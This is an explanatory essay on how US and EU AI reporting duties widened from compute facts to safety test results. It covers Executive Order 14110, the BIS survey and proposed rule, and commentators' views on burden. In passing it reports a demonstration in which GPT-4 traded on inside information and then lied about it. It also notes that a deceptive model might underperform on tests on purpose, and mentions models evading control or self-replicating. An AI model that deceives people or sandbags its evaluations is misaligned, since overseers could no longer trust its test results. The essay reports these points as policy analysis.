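# The widening of AI reporting duties from compute facts to safety test results

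## What a compute notice tells a government

Developers train the largest AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips that run for months. Since 2023, several governments have attached legal duties to training runs above a certain size. They usually measure size by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The amount above which a duty applies is called a compute threshold. The lightest duty a law can attach to a threshold is a compute notice, a short filing of compute facts: who is training or planning to train a model, when, where, and with how much compute.

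Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, went further. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to send the US government their safety test results along with the compute facts, and to describe how they protected the models against theft. The order treated all of this as reporting, but test results take far more work to produce than compute facts, and an official can learn very different things from them.

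### Estimating training compute

A language model is a large collection of parameters, numbers that training adjusts little by little. The training text reaches the model as tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. For every token the computer makes a forward pass, which produces a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, give the resulting rule:

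training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the American threshold.

The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as the extra work that very long texts require. Erben and colleagues checked it against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. The rule gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Only active parameters count, so using the total overstates compute for models that route each token through a small part of the network. If the trillion-parameter model above used only 50 billion parameters per token, its training compute would fall to about 5 × 10^24, a twentieth of the threshold.

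A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed per chip, the training time and the share of peak speed that the chips reach. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, peaks at close to 10^15 operations per second, and language-model training usually reaches 20% to 60% of the peak. At 40%, a cluster of 30,000 H100s would need about 98 days for the trillion-parameter run. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when an outsider has to guess some of the inputs.

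There is less agreement on which operations to count. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training, the long first run on general data. Their reasons are that later fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the compute and that developers repeat it many times on the same model. EU law counts fine-tuning as well. At 1% the choice hardly matters, but the share has grown for some models. Erben and colleagues put it at roughly 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025.

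### Why compute facts are cheap to report

A developer knows its compute facts before training starts because it has to buy or rent the machines. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million in chip rental alone, a sum nobody commits without a plan. Erben and colleagues describe how that plan becomes more precise in stages. Three to twelve months before training, a developer has an approximate parameter count and knows how many chips it can get. Small trial runs two to six weeks before training narrow the compute estimate. In the last days or two weeks, once the developer has committed the machines, it can state a figure with high confidence. A government can therefore learn of a large run before it begins.

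The filing can be short. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that expects to cross the EU threshold reports its compute estimate to two significant figures and describes how it arrived at it. The guidelines allow the estimate to be off by up to 30%.

Officials can check part of the notice against the billing records of cloud companies, which rent out computing power. These records can confirm that a customer had enough machines for long enough, without revealing the model. But they give only an upper limit on the size of a run, since a customer may use rented chips for other work. A developer can also split a run between several cloud companies, and one that owns its data centres has no cloud company's records to check. Comparing the hardware estimate with the parameter estimate will catch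 careless errors, but a developer determined to cheat can falsify both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed the rules in three jurisdictions and found that all of them rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

Developers also reveal little by filing a compute notice, because chip counts and running times do not show how a model works. Parameter counts and the size of the training data are more sensitive, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer hardware figures as the main basis for regulation. But an official who wants to verify a notice by comparing the two estimates needs the sensitive numbers too.

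### What the figure cannot show

Governments care about training compute because capability tends to rise with it. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. Heim and Koessler reason that lower error tends to bring greater capability, which tends to bring greater risk. Each of these relationships is imprecise: a small drop in error can come with a sudden jump in ability on some task, and the harm a capable model does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

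Training compute is a crude guide to a model's capability, as OpenAI's 2025 models show. GPT-5 followed GPT-4.5 as the company's flagship, yet the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* that GPT-5 took less compute to train, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the refinement that follows the long first run. A regulator who ranked the two by compute would have put them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 may also have disappointed OpenAI by comparison with a smaller model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch analyst Josh You said he believed the company thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

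Developers can also add capability after training by giving a model more computing power each time it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed existing threshold rules and found none that attaches a duty to this kind of compute. Some dangerous systems also need very little compute at any stage. MegaSyn, a tool for designing medicines, falls far below a threshold of 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, recounts that when researchers set MegaSyn to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents.

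The figure also does not change with the precautions a developer takes. Suppose two companies each report 1.02 × 10^26 operations. One trains its model to refuse requests for help with nerve agents and guards the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. The other does neither. Their compute notices could be identical. If both companies file before training begins, there is no model yet to examine.

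Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept all this, and treat the threshold as a first filter that picks out the few models that deserve a closer look and spares the rest. Heim and Koessler add that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and less final the duty it triggers should be. They compare this to the practice of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and does a full risk assessment only if it does.

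A compute threshold needs updating even if it is used only as a filter. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimated that whatever the best models can do becomes widely available within a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. A fixed threshold also catches more models as training runs grow. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens of models were about to pass the EU's 2023 threshold of 10^25. More generally, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cautions that thresholds draw attention to what regulators can measure, even where nobody can fully measure the underlying risk.

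### How test results differ

Every training run has a compute figure, even if nobody involved cares about safety, but a test result exists only if somebody designs and runs a test.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that yields a score. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries to find a system's flaws or dangerous capabilities. At a British government summit in November 2023, for example, the testing group Apollo Research showed that GPT-4 could carry out insider trading and then lie about it, though nobody had instructed it to do either. A count of operations could not have revealed this behavior. For reporting laws, safety test results are the findings of such tests and the measures a developer takes in response.

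Test results depend heavily on method. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score, and so can benchmark questions that leaked into its training data. Results may also differ before and after fine-tuning. Developers can choose among rival benchmarks for the same skill. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that red-teaming is even less standardised, so two competent teams may reach different conclusions about the same model. It is hardest to establish that a model lacks a capability. If a red team fails to get instructions for a weapon out of a model, the model may lack the knowledge, or the team may have needed more time. Heim and Koessler add that a company, or a deceptive model, might underperform on purpose.

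Test results are hard to interpret from outside. An official can estimate training compute from a model's parameters and training tokens with simple arithmetic. To judge a test for help with biological weapons, the official needs to know what the testers asked, how hard they tried and whether the answers would work in a laboratory. That takes biologists, some with access to secret information. Checking the result independently also requires access to the model. In 2024 Heim and Koessler doubted that regulators had the necessary expertise, and saw no mature industry of outside testers that could provide it. Governments still want test results because they bear on danger far more directly than compute figures do.

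### Five kinds of duty

A law that uses a compute threshold can ask for very different things once a developer crosses it. In rising order of what they demand, the duties are:

1. Notify compute facts. A developer informs the government that it will start a run of 10^26 operations in March at a named data centre.
2. Report whatever test results and security measures exist. The developer attaches the red-team report it already has, or states that it has none.
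3. Run tests. The developer must find out whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, even if it had planned no such test.
4. Meet a standard. The developer may not go ahead unless the model stays below a fixed score on that test.
5. Obtain approval before release. An agency must issue a licence before any customer can use the model.

A law may require a developer only to describe the physical and cyber security measures that protect the training run and the weights, such as locks and access controls, or it may set a minimum standard for them.

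Lawmakers often combine several of these duties. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a framework from four US senators, Romney, Reed, Moran and King, that would have required notice of development, evaluation of the model and a licence before deployment. The same threshold can also trigger lighter or heavier duties. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Two would require licensing or monitoring above 10^25 operations, while another would prohibit training above it. In the EU, crossing that threshold brings duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

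Read literally, a duty to report existing test results is much closer to a compute notice than to a licence. The developer must hand over information but doesn't have to run a test, reach a score or wait for permission. Yet a worrying result, or a blank where officials expected one, gives them something to react to that a compute figure does not. The dispute is over whether a government that moves from asking for compute facts to asking for test results also ends up, in practice, making developers test, holding them to a standard and deciding which models they may release.

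## How Executive Order 14110 joined test results to the compute notice

Executive Order 14110 combined two ideas that had circulated separately in the summer of 2023. Researchers had proposed that developers register large models with the government, and seven leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities. The order required developers above a compute threshold, similar to one the researchers had suggested, to report on tests like the ones the companies had promised to run.

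### The proposals and promises of July 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divided the regulation of advanced models into three parts. Experts would write safety standards. Developers would register and report, giving regulators "visibility" into their work. An authority would enforce the standards, in the strictest version by requiring a license to release or even develop a model. The paper had 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

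Anderljung and colleagues placed testing for dangerous capabilities under safety standards. Their section on visibility covered how information might reach a regulator: companies could volunteer it, a law could require it, auditors could collect it or whistleblowers could disclose it. They thought governments could start work on standards and visibility at once, but that licensing might overburden the developers of 2023's models. They also advised regulators to demand only information that was clearly necessary, because adversaries could exploit a leak.

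The July 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" presented a compute threshold as one option for deciding which developers to regulate, and favored its simplicity and objectivity. Its example was 10^26 operations, the figure that appeared in Executive Order 14110 that October.

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed something closer to a compute notice. Developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4 would register with a secure government office, perhaps in the Department of Commerce, and describe in confidence each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Nobody could lawfully deploy or use an unregistered model. Registration would bring no other substantive duties "at this point", though the paper called it a foundation for licensing if policymakers later wanted that.

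Even this light proposal went beyond compute facts. Developers learn much of what their models can do by testing them, so a description of known capabilities would draw on test results. But Hadfield and colleagues asked only for what developers already knew, and did not list dangers to report on.

The companies' promises focused much more on testing. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) set out eight commitments, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted that July. The companies agreed to red-team their models for all major public releases and to publish reports on the results. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights by limiting access to staff who needed it and watching for insider threats, and to work toward sharing information with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.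 The commitments set no compute threshold and applied to models more powerful than the leading systems of the day, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

The White House called these commitments, which included running red-team tests and guarding model weights, "only a first step" toward binding obligations. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The order required developers to tell the government what their tests had found and how they were guarding the weights, but it did not legally require them to run the tests or guard the weights. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) therefore overstated the order's effect when it reported in October that the order codified the commitments.

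### What section 4.2 required

The reporting duties are in section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). President Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose them under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defence. The stated aim was to ensure and verify "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

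The duties covered "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from exploiting these abilities.

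A developer can't easily apply that definition before training, because it depends on what the finished model can do. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, Section 4.2(b) applied the duties to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA.

Companies that were developing such a model, or showed an intent to, had to report under three clauses of section 4.2(a)(i).

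Clause (A) covered ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing or producing a model. It is the order's closest equivalent to a compute notice for developers, because it required companies to disclose a training run before it began. The clause does not mention an amount of compute, but a company that reported a planned run was in effect telling officials that it expected to cross the threshold. Clause (A) also covered the physical and cyber protections around the training process, without which an intruder could tamper with the training data and plant a flaw that survives in the finished model.

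Clause (B) covered the ownership and possession of model weights, and the measures taken to protect them. Ownership and possession can differ, for example when a developer stores its weights on a cloud company's machines. An official who knows only the size of a training run cannot tell who could copy the resulting weights.

Clause (C) added the safety test results. Companies had to report how any dual-use foundation model they had developed performed in red-team tests, and to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved the results. The permanent version of this duty referred to tests based on guidance from NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards within the Commerce Department. NIST had 270 days to write the guidance, but Commerce had to start requiring reports within 90. Until the guidance existed,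 companies had to include any red-team results they had on four subjects:

- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them;
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it could replicate itself or spread.

All four have close counterparts in the July commitments. The companies had also promised to test for societal risks such as bias and discrimination, which the interim list left out. The list included biological weapons but not the chemical and radiological risks that were also in the commitments.

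The interim wording covered only testing "that the company has conducted". A company that had never tested whether its model could help with a biological weapon could truthfully reply that it had no results. It was less clear whether the company could give that reply under the permanent wording, which was written on the assumption that there would be tests following NIST's guidance.

The order required companies to provide information "on an ongoing basis", so a company that had given notice of a training run would still be reporting when its testers began work.

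The order's reporting duty for hardware stayed close to compute facts. Under section 4.2(a)(ii), anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report it, including its existence, location and total computing power. The paragraph does not mention how owners protected the machines, what models they trained on them or any test results. The interim threshold was a cluster in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, which is roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of its peak, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

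Section 4.2(c), which rested on a different statute, set a similarly short list of minimum disclosures for American cloud companies with foreign customers. They were to report the customer's identity and the existence of a large training run, and Commerce could require more. Only model developers had the broader duty that included reporting test results and security measures.

### The survey of January 2024

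The Commerce Department gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which surveys the industries that supply the American military. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), published the same day, summarised remarks at Stanford by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who said companies would have to disclose models trained with a significant amount of computing power and provide information on their safety testing.

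The White House emphasized the test results. Its fact sheet of 29 January, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), said that the government had compelled developers to report vital information, "especially AI safety test results". The Independent described the new requirement in the same terms. According to Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024), the White House adviser Ben Buchanan said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". By then officials were presenting the compute threshold mainly as a way to decide which developers had to report.

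None of these announcements described the survey. BIS gave its date and recipients in September in the Federal Register (2024), the government's daily publication for new and proposed rules. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* inferred that the White House's January statement had referred to this survey. BIS described the survey's content only in general terms, as information responsive to section 4.2(a). The BIS press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), called the survey a pilot.

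### How a filing would have worked

The rule BIS proposed on 11 September 2024 would have replaced the one-off survey with quarterly reports. BIS thought at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and estimated that their paperwork would take a combined 5,000 hours a year.

Either a training run of more than 10^26 operations or the acquisition or development of a large cluster would trigger the duty. BIS kept the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second, but the connections now had to exceed 300 gigabits per second and the machines no longer had to be in one data centre. BIS left models trained on biological sequences to a separate survey. It also defined training to include fine-tuning, as EU law does.

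Suppose a company plans a 1 June start for the run of 1.02 × 10^26 operations described earlier. By 15 April it must email BIS a notice of the large runs and clusters it plans for the six months up to 15 October. This email is almost purely a compute notice, with no test results or security information attached.

BIS then sends the company questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer all of them. If BIS considers a filing incomplete, the company has 14 days to submit a revised version, and BIS can keep returning it until nothing is missing. BIS can also ask follow-up questions to clarify an answer, which the company must answer within seven days unless it requests and receives an extension.

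On 22 May the company has not begun training, so it can describe its plans and security measures but has no finished model to red-team. Training on 30,000 H100s would last until early September, so the company could report any results only when answering the questions that followed a later quarterly notice.

Once the company has no large run or new cluster to report, it must email a statement saying so every quarter. It can stop after seven such statements in a row. For example, if its last notice of activity is in October, it sends the statements from the following January through July of the year after that.

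The draft rule was inconsistent about these closing statements. In its introduction, BIS said they confirmed that a company had no additions or changes to its last report, and new test results would have counted as additions. The regulatory text required a company to confirm only that it had no large training run or cluster to report. A company that red-teamed a model after finishing its last run could have truthfully made that statement without disclosing what it had found. This would have mattered little for a developer that kept training large models, because BIS would have sent more questions after each new notice.

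BIS would send the questions to each company after its notice instead of listing them in the regulation. The questions "must address, but may not be limited to" four topics. Three of these repeat clauses (A), (B) and (C) of the order, without the reference to NIST's guidance. The fourth is other information about the safety and reliability of dual-use foundation models, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns. BIS attributed all four topics to section 4.2(a)(i), but the fourth does not appear there.

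This gave BIS wide discretion over what to ask. The fourth topic alone would cover most questions about safety, and officials could also ask about topics not on the list. Without amending the regulation, they could have asked a company, for example, how it decides that a model is ready for release.

The same drafting weakened the order's distinction between models and hardware. In its introduction to the rule, BIS explained that the owner of a cluster would have to report on model weights and red-teaming only if it also developed models, but the regulation itself did not include this limit. A company that built a large data centre but trained no models in it would still have received questions about red-team results, and would presumably have answered that it had none.

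### The defence reasons BIS gave

BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to collect information to administer the Act, including information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS therefore had to connect each kind of information to defence, and it explained those connections in the Federal Register.

| Information | Why it matters for defence | What the government could decide with it |
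|---|---|---|
| How many companies are developing large models or have the hardware to do so, and what the models are like | Makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software need these models to keep up with foreign rivals | Whether to stimulate development or support particular types of model |
| How companies train models to handle different inputs, and how they test safety and reliability | An unpredictable model could cause injury or death where the margin for error is small | Which models defence suppliers can use, and whether their products need to be safer |
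| Security measures, and companies' cybersecurity resources and practices | Hostile actors could disable or manipulate a model that the military relies on | Which models are secure enough for defence products |
| Dangerous capabilities, including red-team results | Foreign adversaries or non-state actors could use the models to develop weapons | Whether to invest in countermeasures, and whether safeguards against theft and misuse are adequate |

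Reliability tests fit this purpose well. A company that builds AI into an aircraft needs to know how the model behaves when sensors give unexpected readings. Red-team results on biological weapons are harder to justify this way, because whether a model can help a terrorist has little bearing on whether it can help fly an aircraft. BIS answered that the defence industry also has to prepare for enemies who use these models. The argument is reasonable, but it would justify collecting information on almost any dangerous technology. The Mercatus Center, a research centre critical of the order, objected that such disclosure requirements stretched the Act beyond its text and history.

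Officials often gave the public a broader reason. Buchanan had talked about safety before public release, which concerns every user of a model, not only the armed forces. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that the information would be vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", although the proposed rule contained no such standards. In the same release, Under Secretary Alan Estevez made the more modest claim that the reports would help officials understand the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems, and would build on the bureau's long history of defence industry surveys.

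Those surveys usually cover subjects such as employment, supply chains, finances, production and research spending, with a few unusual questions for particular industries. The AI reports would have had the same legal protection, which bars the government from publishing what companies submit unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence.

### The charge of mission creep

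Clause (C), which covered test results, was in the order from its first day, 30 October 2023, and the first survey followed within three months. BIS never ran a narrower scheme for developers that it could later have expanded, so the collection of test results was not mission creep from an original plan to count large training runs.

The order required developers to report far more than a compute notice would have, and somewhat more than the registry that Hadfield and colleagues had proposed, which already included known capabilities. But it barely went beyond the companies' July commitments. The companies had agreed to run the tests and publish reports on them, and the order required a smaller group of developers to report the results to the government.

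In the proposed rule, BIS added the fourth topic to the order's reporting duty and gave itself the freedom to ask about other matters. It also asked about companies' cybersecurity resources and practices in general, while the order had mentioned only the protection of training runs and weights. BIS narrowed the duty elsewhere by raising the connection speed at which clusters had to be reported and leaving out models trained on biological sequences. The additions were short, but they mattered more than the cuts because BIS could have used them to ask for more each quarter.

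Anderljung and colleagues had warned in 2023 about a related danger, "regulatory creep", in which regulators would gradually expand the list of capabilities that count as dangerous. They suggested that legislatures could prevent this by specifying the factors a regulator should consider. Congress wrote no such limits for the AI reports. The order let Commerce revise the thresholds, and the rule would have let BIS revise the questions.

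Several supporters of reporting were open about where the programme was heading, although the term "mission creep" suggests that nobody was. The White House had promised binding obligations in July 2023, and Hadfield and colleagues had mentioned licensing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a longer path that begins with companies notifying the government of planned training runs. As models became more capable, regulators could require a risk assessment before each run, such as a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, similar to what operators of nuclear power plants must provide. Eventually a run might need advance approval, which regulators would give only if they were satisfied that the risks were low enough. Opponents of licensing can fairly cite this as evidence that some people see a notice as the first stage of something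 much stricter. It is weaker evidence about Executive Order 14110, whose reporting section gave Commerce no power to stop a training run or a release.

### The revocation and the unfinished rule

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, writes that Trump counted the duty to share safety test results among his predecessor's "radical practices" and saw it as a threat to innovation and to America's lead over China.

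The comment period on the BIS rule had closed the previous October, and the rule seems to have gone no further. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted, but the entry's text was collected in November 2024. The federal government's later *Regulatory Reform Report* lists actions that agencies completed in the 2025 fiscal year. Its Commerce Department entries include a revision of firearms licensing but neither a final version nor a withdrawal of the AI rule. The list covers only actions counted under one of Trump's deregulation orders, so a withdrawal could be missing from it. Most likely, BIS dropped the rule without formally withdrawing it.

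If so, no company ever sent a quarterly notice under the rule, and the survey of January 2024 was the only time BIS is known to have collected reports from developers under section 4.2(a). The revocation cancelled the instruction to collect these reports but did not change the Defense Production Act. BIS had traced its authority under the Act to an order from 2012, so a later president could try to revive the reporting requirement without a new law.

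## The case for keeping reports to compute facts

When BIS invited comments on its draft rule in September 2024, industry groups complained that the reports would take too much expert time, cover too much and put sensitive information at risk. Taken further, those objections would support a notice limited to compute facts, but none of the main trade groups asked for one. The strongest case for minimal reports has to combine objections that different critics raised in support of more modest requests.

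### What the critics asked for

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) asked for reports once a year instead of every quarter. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) would have accepted reports once or twice a year and wanted BIS to ask only about what was critical for national security. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked for the same frequency, for "only essential data points", and for 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions.

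None of the three asked BIS to drop red-team results. CCIA supported the aim of making models safe and reliable, and SIIA even wanted to allow longer, explanatory answers to some of the safety questions. Bullock (2024) reports in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that the leading developers took a similar position. Anthropic wanted reports twice a year and more time to reply. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it only for the purpose stated in the executive order. Neither company objected to mandatory reporting itself, but a libertarian group argued that the whole rule was unlawful.

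The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* welcomed the collection of data about the AI industry but rejected the compute threshold as a poor measure of risk. The center, part of a Washington think tank, wanted the bureau to select models by their performance instead.

A performance threshold is close to the opposite of a compute notice. Developers could apply it only to a finished model, so BIS would have lost its early warning of large training runs, and who had to report would have depended on test results.

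The center's other complaint does support shorter reports. Open-source contributors often work informally and across borders, and the center feared that BIS's questions about the ownership and protection of model weights would discourage them. There is also little point in asking how a developer protects weights it has already published. A compute notice would avoid these problems. But few volunteer projects would have reached the reporting thresholds anyway. Even Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are free to download, used less than half the compute that would have required a report.

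### The burden estimate

BIS estimated that at most 15 companies would have to report, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarterly report, roughly two weeks' work for one person.

The Chamber described 333 hours as the maximum BIS expected from each company, but it is the lowest average consistent with BIS's estimate, which was a single total for all respondents. If only five companies had to report, they would average 1,000 hours each per year, or 250 hours per report.

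Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs clearance from the White House budget office for a survey like this, and the government can't punish anyone for ignoring a survey that lacks it. BIS planned to use the clearance it already held for its surveys of defence industries. It wrote in the Federal Register that the additional hours required no change to the overall totals.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice about extending the clearance, estimated that 28,000 respondents would spend an average of 11 hours each, or 308,000 hours in all. The bureau's *Submission for OMB Review* (2019) gave the same total, so it looks more like a standing allowance than a fresh count. The AI reports would have added only 1.6% to it. But they would have been much more work for the companies concerned than a typical BIS survey, because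 each report would have taken an estimated 83 hours, more than seven times the average response, and the reports were due four times a year. BIS did not explain how it arrived at its estimate of 5,000 hours for the AI reports, or how much of that time would go on compute facts.

All three trade groups thought the estimate was too low. CCIA wrote that it "vastly underestimates" the work, SIIA cited its members' experience, and the Chamber had surveyed its members. But none published its own figure, so an outsider cannot tell whether they had in mind 500 hours per company or 5,000.

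The Chamber was the most specific about whose time a report would take. It expected a report to occupy the staff who manage computing infrastructure, the people who build the models, the evaluation and red-teaming staff, the business teams that forecast customers' demand for computing power, and the lawyers who support them all. A compute notice would need far fewer of these people. Someone has to know which machines the company will use and how large the planned model is, and a lawyer will probably check the filing. The red-teamers are needed only if BIS asks for test results, and explaining those results to officials takes time away from running new tests.

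Bullock thought the rule required little more than "an e-mail or two" every few months. That fairly describes the quarterly notice, but not the answers that had to follow it. It is also hard to put any limit on the work, because BIS can add questions.

Supporters of the rule replied more convincingly that the companies could afford it. BIS described all of them as well-resourced technology companies. In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy judged the cost minimal compared with that of developing large models or running the clusters. Encode Justice, a youth movement that campaigns on AI safety, called the rule "narrow" and "non-burdensome" in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* and noted that it spared small entities.

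By a rough calculation, reporting would add little to the cost of a large training run. If an hour of staff time costs $200, the 333 hours BIS estimated for a year of reports would cost about $67,000. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a single run at the threshold at about $70 million, so the reports would add about 0.1%. If BIS underestimated the work tenfold, they would add about 1%. SIIA worried about emerging start-ups, but one that can spend $70 million on a training run can pay for the paperwork. The worry would become more serious if computing kept getting cheaper and BIS left the threshold where it was.

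The complaint about repeated filings was more reasonable. The Chamber and CCIA could not tell whether a company would have to report on the same cluster every quarter for as long as it operated. CCIA proposed letting the company affirm that nothing had changed instead. BIS had promised a "simple notification" of this kind in the rule's introduction but left it out of the regulation.

Later research has not produced a better estimate. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026) cites a finding that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation, but it gives no figure for AI reports. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over much of the work, including automated tests, transparency filings and correspondence with regulators, though some red-teaming will remain expensive because it depends on people. If they are right,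 writing up test results will get much cheaper even where running the tests does not, and it will be harder to argue that reporting results a company already has is too burdensome. They also suggest capping the cost of heavier duties by having a law take effect only once an automated tool can do the required check below a set price ($10,000 per model in their example).

### Rarer reports or shorter ones

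The trade groups mostly wanted to reduce the burden by having companies report less often. That would remove most of the value of a compute notice, which is useful mainly because it arrives early.

Suppose companies reported once a year, on 15 January, on their plans for the next six months. In February, a company decides to do the 98-day training run described earlier, and it starts on 1 March. The run finishes in early June and the company could release the model that summer, but its next report is not due until the following January. Under the quarterly schedule, BIS would have heard about the run by 15 April, just before its halfway point.

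The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, thought companies should report at least every six months. It also wanted them to notify BIS promptly, for example within a week, if they decided on a large run that was not in their last report. Someone who wants only compute facts has good reason to agree, because a short notice takes little work to send and is nearly useless if it arrives late. Annual reporting makes more sense for long reports, which the trade groups expected BIS to demand.

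### How much information officials can use

SIIA argued that the volume of data "could diminish the value of the information" to BIS. CCIA added that officials would have to review large amounts of it quickly. An official can read 15 short notices in a morning and see what has changed since the last quarter. Fifteen sets of red-team results, each from a company with its own methods, would take specialists much longer, and an important finding could go unread among routine ones.

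SIIA therefore asked for "strict data minimization standards". Data minimisation means collecting only the information needed for a stated purpose. The purpose here was national defence, and SIIA wanted BIS to tailor its requests narrowly to it.

Some supporters of the rule wanted companies to report far more than BIS had asked for. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) urged BIS to collect the raw inputs and outputs of red-team exercises, the outliers that companies leave out of their summaries, and an anonymised profile of each tester, including any financial ties to the developer. MIRI suggested questions about companies' internal forecasts of AI progress, recently departed employees and staff vetting. BIS had adopted none of these ideas, but the open-ended wording of its draft would have let it ask for all of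 them, so critics had reason to fear that the reports would grow.

The Future of Life Institute had a sensible reason to request raw data. Suppose 100 biologists test whether a model makes it easier to develop a biological weapon, and they find an average improvement of 10% over other methods. Ten of them may have found 20% and another ten no improvement. A company that reports only the average leaves out the results that matter most, because one capable attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe. If a company could not share the raw data, the institute would have accepted the range and distribution of results, which fit on a page.

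The risk of overloading officials with information is a good reason to choose questions carefully, but a weaker reason to ask nothing about tests, since one well-chosen page of test results may be more useful to an official than a long inventory of chips.

### The risk of storing the answers

BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Anyone who stole the full set of answers could learn which models had dangerous capabilities, what the red teams had found and how each company protected its weights. Each company already holds this information about its own models, but BIS would have put the findings of up to 15 companies in one place.

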